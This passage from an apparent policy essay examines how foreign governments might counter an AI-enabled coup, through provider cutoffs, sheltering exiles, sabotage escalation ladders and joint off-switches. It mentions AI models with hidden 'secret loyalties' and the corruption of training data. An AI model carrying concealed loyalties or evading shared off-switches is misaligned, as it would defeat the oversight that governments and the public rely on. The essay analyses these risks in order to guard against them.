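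In most other countries, plotters would have to rely on somebody else's AI. If they used it over the internet, the provider could end their access within hours. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The same month, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership. A provider might not notice a coup plot in time, but it could cut off the new government once the coup was public knowledge.

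Open-weight models weaken this threat. Anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. The leading ones come mainly from Chinese companies. In late 2025, open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall, according to an index of AI capabilities. That figure predates most of the models released in 2026, and a lag in months is weak evidence of whether a model can do a particular job.

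Running such a model need not be expensive. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a version of Meta's LLaMA with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on old chips that cost about $60 each. That model is far behind today's best, but a small government could use something like it to sort intercepted messages or draft official documents. The argument about AI-enabled coups requires AI that could replace an army or a civil service, and nobody has shown that an open-weight model could do that.

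A downloaded model could also have secret loyalties. Forethought warns that foreign adversaries could build these into AI systems, and that such loyalties are hard to detect. A ruler who put a Chinese or American model in charge of his guards would be trusting its developer with his safety, much as Niger's junta trusts the Russian troops who helped to save it.

### Exiles and the threat of sabotage

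Besides withholding supplies, foreign governments could shelter people the regime needs. Experts surveyed in 2021 considered a lack of skilled people China's main bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, and sources in the country's EUV lithography project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff. Offering visas to engineers who fled a coup could therefore slow the regime's attempts to replace imports. Exiled officials and AI researchers might also know about hidden loyalties or security weaknesses in the regime's systems. If foreign governments recognised an exiled government, it might gain control of state property abroad, as Juan Guaidó's appointees did with Citgo.

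A more forceful option is sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Their example of an escalation ladder runs from mild to severe:

1. Spies gather information on the project.
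2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt its training data or cause its chips to fail.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those sites.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary. They also think a state could not easily protect itself by building data centres underground, because this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars.

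Their proposal concerns rivalry between states, not coups. But Forethought argues that a successful coup in the leading AI state could eventually give its leaders effective control of the rest of the world. If foreign governments believed that, they would have a much stronger reason to act than they had in Mali or Honduras.

The payoff model shows when the threat of sabotage might deter a plotter. In the earlier example, a plotter with an even chance of success would attempt a coup only if success was worth more than 8, and it was worth 10. If half of that value depended on building better AI, certain sabotage would reduce it to 5 and he would give up. If he saw only a 30 per cent chance of sabotage, the expected value of success would be 8.5 and he would go ahead. The threat would also matter less to someone who wanted only to rule at home with robots he already had.

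The most serious objection to attacking a regime's data centres is the risk of escalation. A government with nuclear weapons might treat such an attack as the start of a war, and one that had just seized power might be especially quick to suspect an invasion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

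Sabotage also requires good information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Foreign intelligence agencies might notice a huge new data centre, but they could easily miss a few executives secretly changing whom an existing system obeys. By the time the agencies found out, the plotters might already control the army. Disrupting a training run would then delay the next model but would not disable the models already in use.

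Attacks on data centres that run those existing models could harm hospitals, banks and other users who had no part in the coup. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and they suggest that AI systems could do this without revealing commercial secrets. They call this idea speculative.

### Oversight by allies before a coup

Allies would have more influence if they had a role in AI projects before anyone tried to seize power. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest shared verification and joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together. Forethought recommends that developers disclose what their models can do and how they use computing power, and that they share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. Allied governments could be among those groups.

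Some proposals would make allies part-owners of the leading AI project. One template is Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964. Its members' votes depended on their share of the investment. Allied engineers could then help test AI models for secret loyalties, and the partners could keep copies of the models outside the host country, so that a group that seized power there would not have a monopoly on the best AI.

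The host government might refuse, because each additional partner gives spies another way to steal the models and a country that leads in AI may not want to share the advantage. Even if it agreed, it would control the buildings, the electricity and the police, so coup leaders could expel foreign inspectors and disconnect a switch that relied on local equipment.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, but expects some technically enforced limits to be harder to remove. An expulsion would at least warn other governments, which could then stop deliveries of chips and machines before the regime had stockpiled them. It would also show undecided officers that foreign governments had noticed.
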